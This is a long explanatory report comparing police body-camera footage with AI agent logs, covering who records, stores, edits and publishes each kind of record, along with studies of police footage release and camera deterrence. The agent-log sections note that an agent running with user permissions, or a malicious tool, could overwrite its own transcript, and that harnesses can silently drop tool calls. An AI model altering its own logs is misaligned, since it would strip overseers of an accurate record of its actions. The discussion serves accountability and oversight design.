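# Police Body-Camera Footage and AI Agent Logs: Who Should Hold the Record?

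## What do body cameras and agent logs record, and who controls the record?

A body-worn camera is a video camera that a police officer wears on the uniform to record encounters with the public. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as sending email or running code, with little step-by-step human direction. Its log records what it received, decided and did. People look for these records when something has gone wrong, such as a shooting or a payment to the wrong account, and the organisation that holds them usually has something to lose from what they show. American police forces have worked under this arrangement for more than a decade, long enough for researchers and journalists to study the results. Companies that deploy agents are still deciding who writes, keeps and may read the logs.

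### How police footage comes to exist

Body cameras spread in the United States after police in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown, an 18-year-old Black man, in 2014. Police said the shooting was self-defence, witnesses disputed this, and weeks of protest followed. Brown's family, campaigners and some police leaders called for cameras, and President Barack Obama made them a central part of his policing reforms. ProPublica reported that the Justice Department provided more than $184 million over the next decade to help forces buy them. One federal grant programme had paid for over 140,000 cameras by 2024, according to the White House budget office's *Body Worn Camera Policy and Implementation*.

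Police agencies adopted body cameras quickly. *Body-Worn Cameras in Law Enforcement Agencies, 2016* (Hyland, 2018), a Justice Department survey, found that 47% of the country's 15,328 general-purpose agencies had acquired cameras by 2016, as had about 80% of local departments with 500 or more full-time officers. The most recent national survey, *Adopting and Implementing Body-Worn Cameras* (Henry, Rojek and colleagues, 2026), found that 91.6% of 699 responding agencies had acquired them. Only 28% of the agencies contacted replied, and those without cameras may have been less likely to, so the true share is probably lower.

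Police forces bought body cameras for accountability, the reason the public heard, but also for other reasons. In Hyland's survey, 82% of agencies cited officer safety as a reason for acquiring cameras, 81% cited civilian complaints, 78% their own legal liability and 73% accountability.

The New York City Police Department (NYPD) runs the country's largest body-camera programme, with more than 29,500 members wearing cameras. According to its policy, NYPD's *Body Worn Cameras* (2026), a camera that is switched on records silent video in a continuous 60-second loop, called a buffer. The officer must press the record button before any police action, such as a vehicle stop or a response to a call. The camera then saves the preceding 60 seconds and records with sound until the officer presses the button again. Officers can stop a recording but cannot pause, mute or edit it on the device. A signal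 from the Taser also starts a recording automatically when an officer activates the weapon.

If an officer doesn't turn the camera on at the start of the shift, it has no buffered footage to save. At the end of the shift, the officer places the camera in a docking station inside a police building, and the files upload to cloud storage. The officer who made each recording then assigns it a category, which determines how long the NYPD keeps it. Homicide recordings are kept indefinitely, arrest recordings for five years, and all others for 39 months. An arrest recording mistakenly placed in the 39-month category could be deleted 21 months early.

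Other forces work similarly. Among agencies with cameras, Henry and colleagues found that 85% had a pre-event buffer and about 70% relied on officers to label footage by hand. Only eight agencies reported cameras that start automatically on a preset trigger. For a traffic stop that ended in a written warning, 58% said they would keep the video for between a month and a year.

### Why the vendor's cloud is not an outside custodian

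About 72% of the agencies with cameras in that survey store their footage in a third party's cloud. Custody means possessing a record and having the power to keep, alter or destroy it. A custodian is independent if it does not answer to the monitored party and that party cannot force it to alter, delete or withhold anything. A cloud vendor whose customer is the police force does not meet that definition, even though the files sit on a company's servers and not in the police station.

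Axon, which makes the NYPD's cameras, also sells police forces cloud storage for their footage. Under Axon's *Master Services and Purchasing Agreement* (2026), the police force owns the footage and is "solely responsible for uploading, sharing, managing and deleting" it. The force sets the retention period, from 30 days to 99 years. Axon may use the files only for purposes such as running and securing the service, fixing faults and enforcing the contract. If the contract ends, Axon keeps the footage for 90 days so the force can retrieve it, then deletes it unless the law forbids deletion.

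Police forces do sign these terms. The Axon contract that the city council of Santa Ana, California, approved for its police in February 2026 has the same clause on deletion and sharing, and under it the customer also "controls and owns" all rights in the footage. Under an older contract with Everett, Washington, Axon discloses footage to outsiders only when legally compelled, and it notifies the agency first so that the agency can object in court. A judge can therefore order the vendor to release its copy, but a complainant gains little by asking the vendor directly.

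In New York, a federal court appointed a monitor in *Floyd v. City of New York* who is the only outside party able to view footage directly in the NYPD's storage system. The monitor does not store any footage. The Civilian Complaint Review Board, which investigates misconduct complaints, receives its video from the NYPD, sometimes with redactions.

### What an agent log holds

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the British and American government AI testing institutes and elsewhere, uses "log" to mean any record generated when someone uses an AI system. A log can hold the instructions and messages given to the model, its replies and written reasoning, its tool calls and their results, and details such as timestamps and error codes.

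For example, suppose a hotel uses an agent to handle its booking inbox, with an instruction that any refund above £100 needs the duty manager's approval. At 09:14 a guest named Ward writes to cancel and asks for £240 back. The log begins with the hotel's instructions and the guest's message. It then records the model's reply, which contains a line of reasoning and a tool call that searches the bookings for "Ward". The tool's output lists two bookings under that name. The model picks one and requests a refund. The software holds the request, shows the manager the name and the amount, and records the manager's approval at 09:16. The last entries are the payment system's confirmation and the email to the guest.

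If a hotel's AI agent confuses two guests named Ward and refunds the wrong one, the fault could lie with the model that picked the booking, the hotel that wrote the instructions or the manager who approved the payment. Deciding which depends on details that only the log preserves, such as whether the manager's screen mentioned a second booking. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a standard from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software-security guidance, under which audit logs should record who approved an action, when, with what parameters and with what outcome.

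The harness, the software that runs the agent and passes on its tool calls, writes all of this down. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, distinguishes logging built into the agent's own software from logging that intercepts traffic at an outside boundary, such as a gateway between the agent and its tools. Built-in logging has direct access to the agent's internal workings, but it also means that the software under examination controls the record. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them, only the harness wrote the record.

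Several parties may then have access to the log. The operator, the organisation that deploys the agent (here the hotel), normally chooses the harness's settings and where the log is stored. The developer, the company that builds the model, may hold a second copy, because each request to a hosted model passes through its servers. A cloud company may own the disks. For example, Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, saves session transcripts as plain text on the user's own machine for 30 days unless the user changes the setting. Anthropic's standard retention period for commercial customers is also 30 days, but enterprise customers can arrange for it to retain no data. The local transcripts are not encrypted, and Anthropic says the operating system's file permissions are their only protection.

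An agent that runs commands with the user's permissions could edit its own transcript. Most agents write to a simple text file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). Operators can also choose not to make some records. OpenAI's kit for building agents logs model outputs, tool calls and handoffs between agents by default, but the company's guide, *Tracing*, explains that a single setting turns this logging off.

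### Who the record could incriminate

The monitored party is whoever could be blamed based on the record. In both fields that means an individual and at least one organisation, which in policing are the officer and the force. Their interests can diverge, as when a force dismisses an officer over what the video shows, but a lawsuit over a shooting may threaten both. Forces have also tended to give their own people access to the footage first. Hyland found that in 2016 about 60% of agencies with cameras in service let the recording officer view the video without a formal request, while about 20% gave the district attorney the same access.

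With agents, the individual is the agent, and the organisations are its operator and developer. No one can fine or dismiss an agent, so the consequences fall on the companies. The hotel may well want the log to show that the model failed to follow clear instructions, while the developer may want it to show that the instructions were careless.

Security work on agent logs tends to focus on tampering by the agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that a centre within the US standards institute NIST has called for logging that resists tampering "by the agent systems themselves". Such logging is useful because an attacker who takes over an agent would want to erase the traces. But it would not stop the hotel from deleting the log, just as a police force can still delete footage from a body camera that does not let officers edit it.

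### Five powers within "control"

"Control of the record" covers five separate powers. The table shows who usually holds each one. Court orders and statutes can override any of these arrangements, and the law already requires some operators and developers to keep logs.

| Power | Typical US police force | Typical agent deployment |
|---|---|---|
| To decide what is recorded | The force writes the rules; the officer presses the button | The harness's makers by design; the operator through settings |
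| To store | A vendor's cloud, or the force's own servers | The operator's machine or rented cloud; often a partial copy with the developer |
| To alter or delete | The force; the officer indirectly, by choosing the category | The operator; sometimes the agent or its tools; the developer for its own copy |
| To grant access | The force | The operator; the developer for its own copy |
| To publish, and choose when | The force | The operator or the developer, each for its own copy |

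A reform can move one of these powers and leave the other four where they were. A cloud contract moves storage, and the court order in *Floyd* moved access for a single viewer. The NYPD kept control of publication. It decides within 30 days when to release video of a serious incident, and its policy is to release "representative samples". In September 2017, its officers shot and killed Miguel Richards in his Bronx apartment, the first killing by New York police recorded on a body camera. According to *How Police Have Undermined the Promise of Body Cameras* (Umansky and Farooq, 2023), the department selected and posted a compilation of footage from four officers a week later, while the commissioner told the force that the officers had shown exceptional restraint. Richards's father later learned that the department had not released everything.

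Some restrictions on access are reasonable. NYPD officers may not record interviews with victims of sex crimes, and the department blurs faces before releasing footage. A full agent log can be just as intrusive. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that it may contain the whole task, the personal data the agent retrieved and details of the agent's access rights, which make it a valuable target for thieves. Privacy is a reason to limit who sees a record, but a much weaker reason to let the party under scrutiny decide who sees it.

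The power to alter a record affects its integrity, meaning whether it has been changed since it was written, while the power to record affects its completeness, meaning whether it includes everything that should have been recorded. A video that begins after the first blow can be unaltered and still incomplete. The same is true of the hotel's log if the agent first tried to refund £2,400 and the harness rejected the request without recording it. Cryptographic seals such as hash chains protect integrity but cannot make a record complete.

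Such gaps already occur without any intent to hide something. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, as released and kept a separate ledger of the traffic between harness and model. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and saved neither the calls nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records had lost tool calls in this or a similar way, yet each looked complete and orderly. The model provider's stored copy of those calls matched the researchers' ledger byte for byte. A provider's copy can therefore reveal what a harness left out, if the provider has kept one and is willing to produce it.

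## How often do police withhold or delay footage?

The best national figure comes from ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom that tried to trace the video of every killing by American police in June 2022. Its reporters chose a month far enough in the past that investigations should have ended. They counted 101 deaths in 34 states and confirmed that body-camera video existed for 79 of those deaths. More than a year after the killings, the public could see footage of only 33 of the 79 (42%).

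The reporters then filed records requests for the other 46 videos. Agencies refused or did not reply in 26 cases. In 14, they would release the video only if the reporters paid, and the price was $19 in Lowndes County, Georgia, but almost $16,000 in Hillsborough County, Florida. They eventually released the last six for free. Someone who requested every video could therefore have seen footage of 39 killings for free, or 53 by paying every fee, but not the remaining third of the recorded cases.

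The 42% figure slightly overstates how often police choose to release footage. It includes footage that victims' families released, and in 14 cases police published footage because a law or their own policy required it.

Police killed at least 1,201 people in 2022, so the June cases are about a twelfth of the total. If June was a typical month, the margin of error around 42% runs from roughly 31% to 53%. The sample is large enough to show that withholding is common, but not whether police have become more open over time or how states compare, since 79 cases across 34 states come to about two each. The sample also covers only deaths, and footage of a rough arrest or an unlawful search attracts less press attention and may reach the public less often.

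Some local figures are lower. Philadelphia police killed at least 27 people after the city signed its camera contract in 2017, and ProPublica found that the public had seen body-camera video of two of those deaths. In South Carolina, police killed at least 19 people in 2023 and had released footage of three of the deaths by December, according to Umansky and Farooq. Both counts include any killings that no camera recorded, so they are not directly comparable with the 42%.

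A count of public videos also does not distinguish families who have seen the footage from those who have not. In Topeka, Kansas, relatives of Christopher Kelley watched the video of his death. Their lawyer says it shows him running for a gap between the officers, while the district attorney says he charged at them with a knife. The city refused to publish the video, so the public cannot check either account. In Savannah, Georgia, police had not shown Saudi Arai Lee's family any footage.

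The Associated Press had run a smaller test three years before those killings. Foley (2019) reported in *AP analysis* that AP journalists requested video of about 20 recent incidents in a dozen states and received none that was not already public, though a few requests were still pending. The AP chose the incidents itself, and several involved disputed force or fired officers, so the result does not give a national refusal rate. Because the incidents were recent, the test mostly measured access to video during open investigations, whereas ProPublica measured what remained hidden long afterwards. One county told the AP that it could keep video of a motorist's fatal shooting secret forever, although the investigation had already cleared the deputy.

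Long delays have continued. In May 2026, police in Greensboro, North Carolina, published video of an August 2025 killing, after a judge granted a request for its release, according to WFAE's *Greensboro Police Department publicly releases body camera footage of 2025 fatal shooting* (2026).

### New York's two 30-day rules

New York City has twice promised to publish video of serious incidents within 30 days, so its police force's record can be compared with that deadline.

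When the NYPD introduced body cameras in 2017, it did not commit to publishing any footage automatically. A November 2019 policy gave the commissioner 30 days to decide whether to release footage, according to Communities United for Police Reform's *Under New Body Camera Policy, NYPD Still Controls the Video*. In June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder, Mayor Bill de Blasio required the NYPD to publish all footage within 30 days when an officer fired a gun that hit or could have hit someone, or when a Taser or other force caused death or serious injury (New York City Mayor's Office, *Mayor de Blasio Announces New Body Camera Footage Policy*, 2020). The mayor said the commissioner could no longer withhold such footage at his discretion, according to Goldman's *NYPD must release body-cam footage within 30 days* (2020).

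By December 2023 the city had recorded 380 of these "critical incidents". ProPublica reviewed NYPD data and found that the department had released video of 64 of them and met the deadline twice. The share released was somewhat higher for shootings in 2023. Officers had shot at civilians 28 times by early December, and the department had published footage of seven of those shootings, none of them among the latest 16.

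In a 2021 statement, NYPD spokesperson Sergeant Jessica McRorie said the department published video of critical incidents within 30 days, unless an investigation was complex, a court intervened, or a family needed time to watch the video first. Those exceptions could explain late releases, but probably not the 316 incidents for which the department released no video. When Umansky and Farooq asked about those incidents, a spokesperson cited an internal order that allows the department to withhold video because of laws or department policy, but did not say which policies applied.

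In March 2026 Mayor Zohran Mamdani and Police Commissioner Jessica Tisch announced a new 30-day deadline for releasing body-camera footage. The NYPD already had a fixed timeline on paper, dating from 2020, though some coverage, including *New NYPD Body Camera Policy Establishes 30-Day Deadline to Release Footage* (2026), reported that it had none. The internal order left a wide exception, and Gothamist's *Mamdani mandates 30-day NYPD body camera release after delays under Adams* (2026) reported that the earlier deadline had no formal enforcement mechanism. It was also unclear how Mamdani would enforce the new one.

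The new rule's deadline applies to shootings in which an officer hits someone, and to other force that causes serious injury or death, according to Putman in *NYPD tightens bodycam policy to 30-day release of most critical incident videos*. The rule is narrower in one respect than the 2020 policy, which also covered shots that could have hit someone but missed.

Most of the improvement in New York came before the 2026 rule. Gothamist calculated that the NYPD took an average of 276 days to release footage under Keechant Sewell, Mayor Eric Adams's first police commissioner. The average fell to 91 days under her successor, Edward Caban, and to 25 under Tisch, who took over in November 2024. These averages cover only released footage, so a force could improve its average by never releasing footage of difficult cases. They also hide long delays in individual cases. Under Tisch, for example, the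 NYPD took 48 days to publish video of a shooting on 5 December 2024, as its *Release of Body Worn Camera Footage from an Officer Involved Shooting* (2025) shows.

After the March rule, the NYPD met the release deadline in at least four cases. Its *Release of Body Worn Camera Footage from an Officer Involved Shooting* (2026) came 22 days after a shooting on 2 April. It published video of a 9 April shooting after 15 days and of an 11 April shooting after 20 days. Norwood News' *NYPD Releases Bodycam Footage of Fordham Road Pursuit, Crash & Police-Involved Shooting* (2026) reports a 26-day wait for video of a shooting on 21 June. This is a clear change from two on-time releases in more than three years. These cases don't establish a compliance rate, which would require a list of every incident the rule covers, including any whose footage the NYPD has not published.

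### Asking for footage under New York's records law

The 30-day rule does not cover footage of an ordinary stop or arrest. People must request that footage under the state's Freedom of Information Law. The NYPD decides what to release, and courts can review its decisions. The New York City Comptroller's *NYPD Does Not Comply with FOIL Obligations for Body Worn Camera Footage* (2025) examined 5,427 such requests from 2020 to 2024 and found that the department missed the city's standard limit of 25 business days in 85% of cases. The department took an average of 133 business days, or about six months, to grant or deny a request. It missed its own, looser target of 95 business days more than half the time.

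Auditors found that about 4% of requests for NYPD footage (223 of 5,427) had taken more than 275 business days, which is over a year. These figures do not support the comptroller's headline claim that the NYPD takes over a year to produce footage in 20% of cases. The 20% is a share of only the slowest requests, the 1,137 that had taken more than 200 business days. Both percentages measure the time to a decision, which could be a refusal, rather than the time to produce a video.

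Requesters filed 355 appeals over the same period, and the NYPD granted 344 of them. The comptroller took this 97% success rate as evidence of a "dramatically over-restrictive policy". That is a fair reading for the people who appealed, since the department nearly always changed its first answer. But people with strong cases or lawyers are probably more likely to appeal, so the rate does not show how many of the other refusals were wrong. A granted appeal also does not necessarily produce a complete video. The New York City Comptroller's *NYPD's Oversight of the Body-Worn Camera Program* (2025) reports that the NYPD agreed with the auditors that it needed more legal staff to answer requests.

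These figures describe footage that someone requested. The same auditors also checked whether officers had started recording late, stopped early or never recorded at all, which are separate problems that publication rules cannot fix.

### What the Richards video left out

A police force can publish footage quickly and still mislead through selective release, which means publishing the parts of a record that favour its holder and withholding the rest. The compilation that the NYPD posted after officers killed Miguel Richards in September 2017 is a well-documented example, because a court later ordered the department to hand over almost everything it had removed.

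Richards's landlord had not seen him for some time and asked police to check on him. Officers found him standing still in his bedroom with a knife, and one thought he might also have a gun. After about 15 minutes, one officer fired a Taser and two others fired 16 bullets. Eight officers at the scene wore cameras. The compilation police released used footage from four of them and ended as police opened fire, according to *NYPD releases bodycam footage showing fatal police shooting of Bronx man*, a newspaper report that the NYC PBA, the police union, reposted. Police also planned to release a 49-minute excerpt.

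The day after the NYPD posted the compilation, a legal charity called New York Lawyers for the Public Interest requested the unedited video from every officer involved. The department refused. After the charity appealed, the department released eight videos in November 2017 but withheld or obscured about 18 minutes, mostly from after the shooting. The charity sued, and a state trial judge, W. Franc Perry, ordered the department to disclose nearly all of that footage in *New York Lawyers for the Pub. Interest v New York City Police* (2019).

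The NYPD argued that the public's interest in how officers dealt with a man in a mental health crisis ended when the shooting stopped. Perry rejected this because the officers had continued to deal with him afterwards. The department also cited the family's privacy, but Richards's parents swore that the NYPD had never asked them and that they wanted the footage published.

In the withheld minutes, according to Umansky and Farooq, one officer remarked that Richards was still alive, and another replied with an order to handcuff him. Officers turned him over so roughly that his head could be heard hitting the floor. More than three minutes passed before anyone gave him medical help. Officers searching the room found a small plastic toy gun. The judge wrote that Richards had "apparently raised" it, but the video does not show him holding it.

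None of this proves that the shooting was unlawful, and the knife was visible in the footage that the NYPD published first. The withheld material mattered because it recorded how officers treated a dying man, which could expose them and the city to criticism. Even the earlier footage was less favourable to the officers than the commissioner's praise for their restraint. The department's investigators, who had access to all of it, concluded in 2018 that the shooting was justified. But they found that Richards "was contained and posed no immediate threat", and that the two officers had broken policy by acting without a supervisor's permission. They recommended disciplinary charges, but the commissioner overruled them and docked the officers three days' holiday for stopping for pizza on the way to the call.

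Perry found that the NYPD had a reasonable legal basis for withholding the footage before the parents consented, noted that it had published a good deal voluntarily, and refused to make it pay the charity's legal costs. He did not accuse the department of acting dishonestly.

### Edited video published beside the originals

Some accounts of selective release are less well supported. In January 2022, police in Raleigh, North Carolina, shot and killed Daniel Turcios in front of his family after a car crash. ProPublica reported that police first released an edited video supporting their claim that he had threatened officers with a knife, and released the full video only after public pressure. Local coverage from the time describes a different sequence. The police chief petitioned a court for permission to publish the footage, as North Carolina law requires. On 4 February, 24 days after the killing,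 the department released a captioned summary and sixteen unedited videos together, according to WHQR's *Newly released Raleigh police video offers more perspective on killing* (2022). Police had asked to publish nearly three hours of video in total, according to WRAL's *Body camera shows man killed by Raleigh police swinging knife at officers*.

Perchick (2022) reported in *Video released in I-440 police shooting that killed Daniel Turcios in January* that the family declined an offer to view the footage first. The footage supported parts of both sides' accounts. Turcios held a pocket knife and did not drop it when told to, but he was walking away when an officer shot him in the back with a Taser. After he fell, he swung the hand holding the knife towards an officer, and another officer fired twice, then three more times as Turcios tried to stand.

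The summary slowed down some moments and added captions, so police still chose what to emphasise. But anyone who distrusted it could check it against the original recordings, which was not possible with the first Richards compilation. After a shooting that May, the Raleigh Police Department (2022) also published a captioned compilation alongside the complete recordings that a court had authorised for release.

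In Aurora, Colorado, police published only an edited video of the killing of Kilyn Lewis, who was unarmed. A judge ruled that this broke state law and ordered the department to release all the footage, according to RCFP's *Judge orders Aurora Police Department to release unedited bodycam footage*. Editing is also a concern in New York, where the NYPD usually opens its videos with its own account of events. Yul-san Liem of the Justice Committee, a group that campaigns against police violence, told Gothamist that faster release "doesn't address the real issue" if the footage still serves the department's interests.

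### How good are the reasons for withholding?

Police are not always free to decide whether to release footage. In North Carolina, only a judge can authorise publication, and laws in Alabama, Kansas and South Carolina make footage confidential by default. ProPublica found that lobbying groups for police and prosecutors had helped defeat attempts to widen access in several states. Where forces do have discretion, they usually give one or more of four reasons for withholding or delaying footage.

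Privacy can be a reason to withhold footage, because a body camera can record the inside of a home, an injured child or a stranger's medical emergency, and the people recorded rarely chose to be there. Blurring and muting solve much of this problem. Raleigh police, for example, blurred a child's face and Turcios's body and published the rest. Privacy is a weaker reason when a force cites the privacy of a dead person's family without consulting them, as the NYPD did with Richards.

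In the Richards case, the NYPD argued that witnesses who had called 911 or helped officers might face retaliation, and that fear of it could discourage others from calling. The charity accepted that the department could blur their faces. Perry still ordered the department to release their voices, because it had already published some of them unaltered and the landlord had spoken to the press. He called the remaining danger speculative. A more specific threat might have justified more redaction.

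**Open investigations.** Eleven departments in ProPublica's sample said they could not release footage while an investigation continued. Some delay is reasonable because a witness who has watched the video may describe what it shows instead of what they remember. That concern should lessen once investigators have interviewed the main witnesses. In the Turcios case, this took about three weeks. The district attorney told the court that most key interviews were complete, and the judge found that publication would not interfere with the state's inquiry, according to INDY Week.

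The usual exemption for investigations exists partly to stop suspects from learning what evidence police have. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told the AP that this reason makes little sense for body cameras, since officers know they are under investigation and can often watch the video. Withholding the footage still keeps it from the public and other witnesses.

An open investigation can delay the release of footage for a long time, as the case of Kawaski Trawick shows. In April 2019, NYPD officers shot and killed Trawick in his Bronx apartment 112 seconds after arriving. He was holding a knife and a stick. The department refused to release any footage for more than a year and a half. In 2020, the district attorney published part of the video, which showed one officer trying to stop his partner from using force. The NYPD released the full video the day before a hearing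 in a lawsuit that New York Lawyers for the Public Interest had brought, and said its investigation had just finished.

At a hearing in October 2021, Judge Eileen Rakower said the NYPD's "blanket denials were in bad faith". In November she ruled that the NYPD had withheld the footage illegally and ordered it to pay the charity's legal costs, ProPublica reported. Perry had not required the NYPD to pay legal costs in the Richards case. Milbank (2021), the charity's law firm, says Rakower's ruling also covered footage of the police shooting of Michael Cordero.

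One argument for delaying release is that publicity may unfairly influence jurors, prosecutors or disciplinary panels. When news organisations sought footage from a case involving two North Carolina Highway Patrol troopers, a lawyer for the patrol told a judge that publication could "apply pressure to decision makers", according to ABC11's *Judge agrees to release video in crash that led to dismissed cases*. He asked for a delay until the investigations ended. The judge decided that the investigations did not outweigh the public interest and ordered release as soon as possible, INDY Week reported.

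Forces that publish quickly provide a partial test of these concerns. Seattle's policy calls for release within 72 hours of a critical incident, and a city law in Akron, Ohio, requires it within a week. Akron officials published video from eight officers after police killed Jayland Walker in June 2022. It showed officers shooting him 46 times in less than ten seconds, and protests followed, so the fear of unrest was justified. The criminal process still continued, and a grand jury decided the following April not to indict the officers. The case shows that a force can publish within days without halting the investigation, although one case can't rule out that early publication sometimes affects a jury.

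The NYPD has also released footage faster when its own officers did not fire. On 8 October 2026, federal immigration officers shot Oscar Belgal in his car in Marble Hill, with his five-year-old son beside him. The next day, the NYPD published body-camera video of its officers taking him to hospital, Feuerherd (2026) reported in *NYPD rushed man shot by ICE to hospital in police SUV*. The footage was simpler to release than video of a police shooting because it did not show the gunfire, but the case still involved a seriously wounded man, bystanders and an incident less than two days old. Wang (2026), in *NYPD Releases ICE Shooting Bodycam Footage*, reported growing calls for the immigration agency to publish its own video quickly.

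## Do cameras change police conduct when officers control them?

Supporters of body cameras hoped that officers would use less force if they knew they were being recorded. The idea comes from deterrence theory, which holds that people break rules less often when they expect to be caught. But most police forces rely on the officer to press the record button, and a camera may not deter someone who can leave it off.

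The first randomised trial, in the Californian city of Rialto (population about 100,000), had encouraging results. Researchers randomly assigned nearly 1,000 police shifts over a year to be worked with or without cameras. The department's 54 front-line officers were asked to record every encounter with the public on camera shifts and to carry no camera on the others. *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) reports that officers used force about half as often on camera shifts, and that complaints fell by about 90% from the year before. The use-of-force result is more reliable, because the complaints figure compares one year with another and something else may have changed in between.

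### When officers chose what to record

Ariel and colleagues repeated the Rialto design at ten sites with 2,122 officers and 4,915 shifts. On camera shifts, officers had to start recording as soon as they left their vehicle to deal with someone, and to tell the person about the camera. The rules allowed a few exceptions, such as serious sexual offences and meetings with informants. On average, cameras made no difference to the use of force, which the researchers defined as physical restraint beyond handcuffing, but force fell at some sites and rose at others.

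The researchers then grouped the sites by how closely officers had followed the rules, using information from the police departments and data from the cameras. A camera shift with no footage counted as a breach, as did a no-camera shift with a minute or more of footage.

| What officers did | Sites | Officers | Force on camera shifts, compared with no-camera shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the rules on both kinds of shift | 3 | 160 | 37% lower |
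| Chose when to record on camera shifts, followed the rules on the others | 3 | 315 | 71% higher |
| Used their own discretion on both kinds of shift | 4 | 1,647 | No difference |

This pattern is only suggestive evidence that cameras deter less when officers control the switch. The researchers randomly chose which shifts had cameras, but not which sites followed the rules. A department that can get its officers to record every encounter probably supervises them closely in other ways, and that supervision may be why cameras work there. A proper test would randomly assign officers either to record every encounter or to choose when to record. Also, only three sites followed the rules, and two of them had fewer than 25 officers each.

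Ariel and colleagues speculate that the 71% increase in force arose because officers switched their cameras on when an encounter was already turning violent, which made the other person more aggressive. Some of the increase may also come from better reporting. The trials relied on officers' own reports of force, and officers who know a recording exists may report an incident they would otherwise have left out.

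*Body-worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, combined 30 studies. Officers with cameras used force 6.8% less often, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 19.5% less to 7.9% more, so cameras may have had no effect. Complaints fell by a statistically significant 16.6%, but the reviewers could not tell whether officers were behaving better or people were just less likely to complain.

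The reviewers also compared police agencies by how much choice their policies gave officers over recording. Use of force was 15.8% lower with cameras where officers had little or no choice, and 22.1% higher where they had wide choice. Neither figure is statistically significant alone, but the overall trend is. However, ten of the 26 results on use of force came from Ariel's ten sites, so the review partly repeats that evidence.

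A newer review, *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (2025), reached a similar overall result. Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues pooled 18 American studies of police reforms, ten of them about cameras, and found an 11% reduction in force that was not statistically significant. They noted that few studies had checked whether police carried out the reform as planned.

### Washington's officers recorded, and nothing changed

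The largest trial counts against the view that studies find weak effects because officers leave their cameras off. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock randomly gave cameras to 1,189 police officers in Washington, DC, and compared them with 1,035 officers without cameras. They estimated that cameras led to 74 more uses of force per 1,000 officers per year, with a standard error of 87, so the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between about 100 fewer and 245 more. They found no significant effect on complaints either.

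Officers with cameras clearly used them a great deal, uploading about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for officers in the other group. On 98% of days in 2016, the force averaged at least one video for every call that an officer with a camera attended. That average could hide some missing recordings, since several officers at one call may each upload a video, and it doesn't show whether recordings started on time.

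Yokum and colleagues considered two other explanations for finding no effect. Officers with and without cameras attended about a third of calls together, so those without often worked in front of one. If that had improved everyone's behaviour, force should have fallen in both groups after the cameras arrived, but it fell in neither. Bystanders' phones and security cameras may also have already deterred whatever force filming can deter. To check this, the researchers looked at force at night, when fewer other cameras are around, and again found no effect.

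The Washington result suggests that frequent recording is not enough to change conduct. It does not show whether officers would behave differently if someone else held the footage. Of the 30 studies that Lum and colleagues reviewed, 29 compared officers with cameras to officers without them, and the other added a spoken warning. None tested whether officers use less force when an outside body keeps the recordings or when their department has to publish them.

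### How often officers leave the camera off

Much footage can go missing even when policy requires officers to record, as New York's records show. The New York City Comptroller found that officers had started recording late or stopped early in 1,436 of 7,797 videos (18%). The NYPD could find no file for another 4,319 emergency dispatches (36%). If each video belongs to a separate dispatch, as the percentages imply, the auditors found a video with neither fault for only about half of the dispatches.

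A missing file may mean that an officer left the camera off, that someone mislabelled or deleted the video, or that the officers had nothing to record. Regular checks would help distinguish these cases, but the NYPD had no independent review of how often officers switched their cameras on. Its rules require sergeants to review five randomly chosen videos a month, but it could not produce the paperwork for 87 of the 165 months the auditors requested.

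Other cities have similar gaps. Peterson and Lawrence (2024) studied more than a million instances of officers attending events in Milwaukee. Officers activated their cameras in 41.5% of calls for service and 44.1% of the activities they started themselves. In Phoenix, *The Achilles Heel of Police Body-Worn Cameras* (Katz and Huff, 2022) linked activation across 146,601 incidents to the officer, the situation, the organisation and the neighbourhood, so the choice to record was not random.

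### Two Brazilian trials

Two trials in Brazil tested cameras on police forces that left many encounters unrecorded, and their results differed widely. In the southern state of Santa Catarina, Barbosa, Fetzer and colleagues randomly assigned cameras to 150 officers and compared them with 295 others over three months in 2018 (*Monitoring Technology*, 2021). Police reported using force in 0.69% of dispatches without a camera and 0.26% of those with one, a fall of about 61%. Because force was so rare, the 61% figure depends on a small number of incidents.

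Officers recorded only 24% of the dispatches where a camera was present. Many dispatches involve no contact with the public, but even allowing for those, officers appear to have filmed less than half of what they should have, based on Barbosa and colleagues' figures. A camera may therefore deter officers even when it is off, perhaps because they think a colleague could switch it on or a supervisor could ask why it was off. Police leaders strongly supported the trial, so officers had some reason to think someone would check.

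Barbosa and colleagues also give a reason to doubt the null results elsewhere. Officers with and without cameras often attend the same calls, so comparing the two groups can hide the effect of having a camera at the scene. Barbosa's team avoided this by comparing individual dispatches. When they analysed their data in the cruder ways earlier studies used, the effect shrank. This could explain part of the Washington result, although the researchers there found no drop in force in either group.

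The other trial took place in Rocinha, a favela of about 120,000 people in Rio de Janeiro, where residents had good reason to distrust police accounts of missing video. In 2013, officers there tortured and killed a bricklayer, Amarildo de Souza. Security cameras had filmed him entering a police building, and the unit's commander claimed de Souza had left by a door where the camera was broken.

In *Warriors and Vigilantes as Police Officers* (2023), Magaloni, Melo and Robles randomly assigned cameras to shifts in Rocinha for a year and tracked 857 officers. Officers usually wore the cameras but did not record about half of the encounters they registered, although the rules required them to. On camera shifts, stop-and-searches and similar activities fell by 39%, which residents who complained of slaps and threats may have welcomed. But responses to emergency calls also fell by 43%, and responses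 to people asking for help in the street fell by 60%. Magaloni and colleagues think many officers avoided the public so they would not have to record.

Officers who said they had injured someone in the past year recorded less than their colleagues. A force with a high average recording rate could therefore still miss the encounters that matter most. Supervision seemed to help, since officers who reported more frequent checks on their camera use recorded more. However, only 30% said anyone checked them often.

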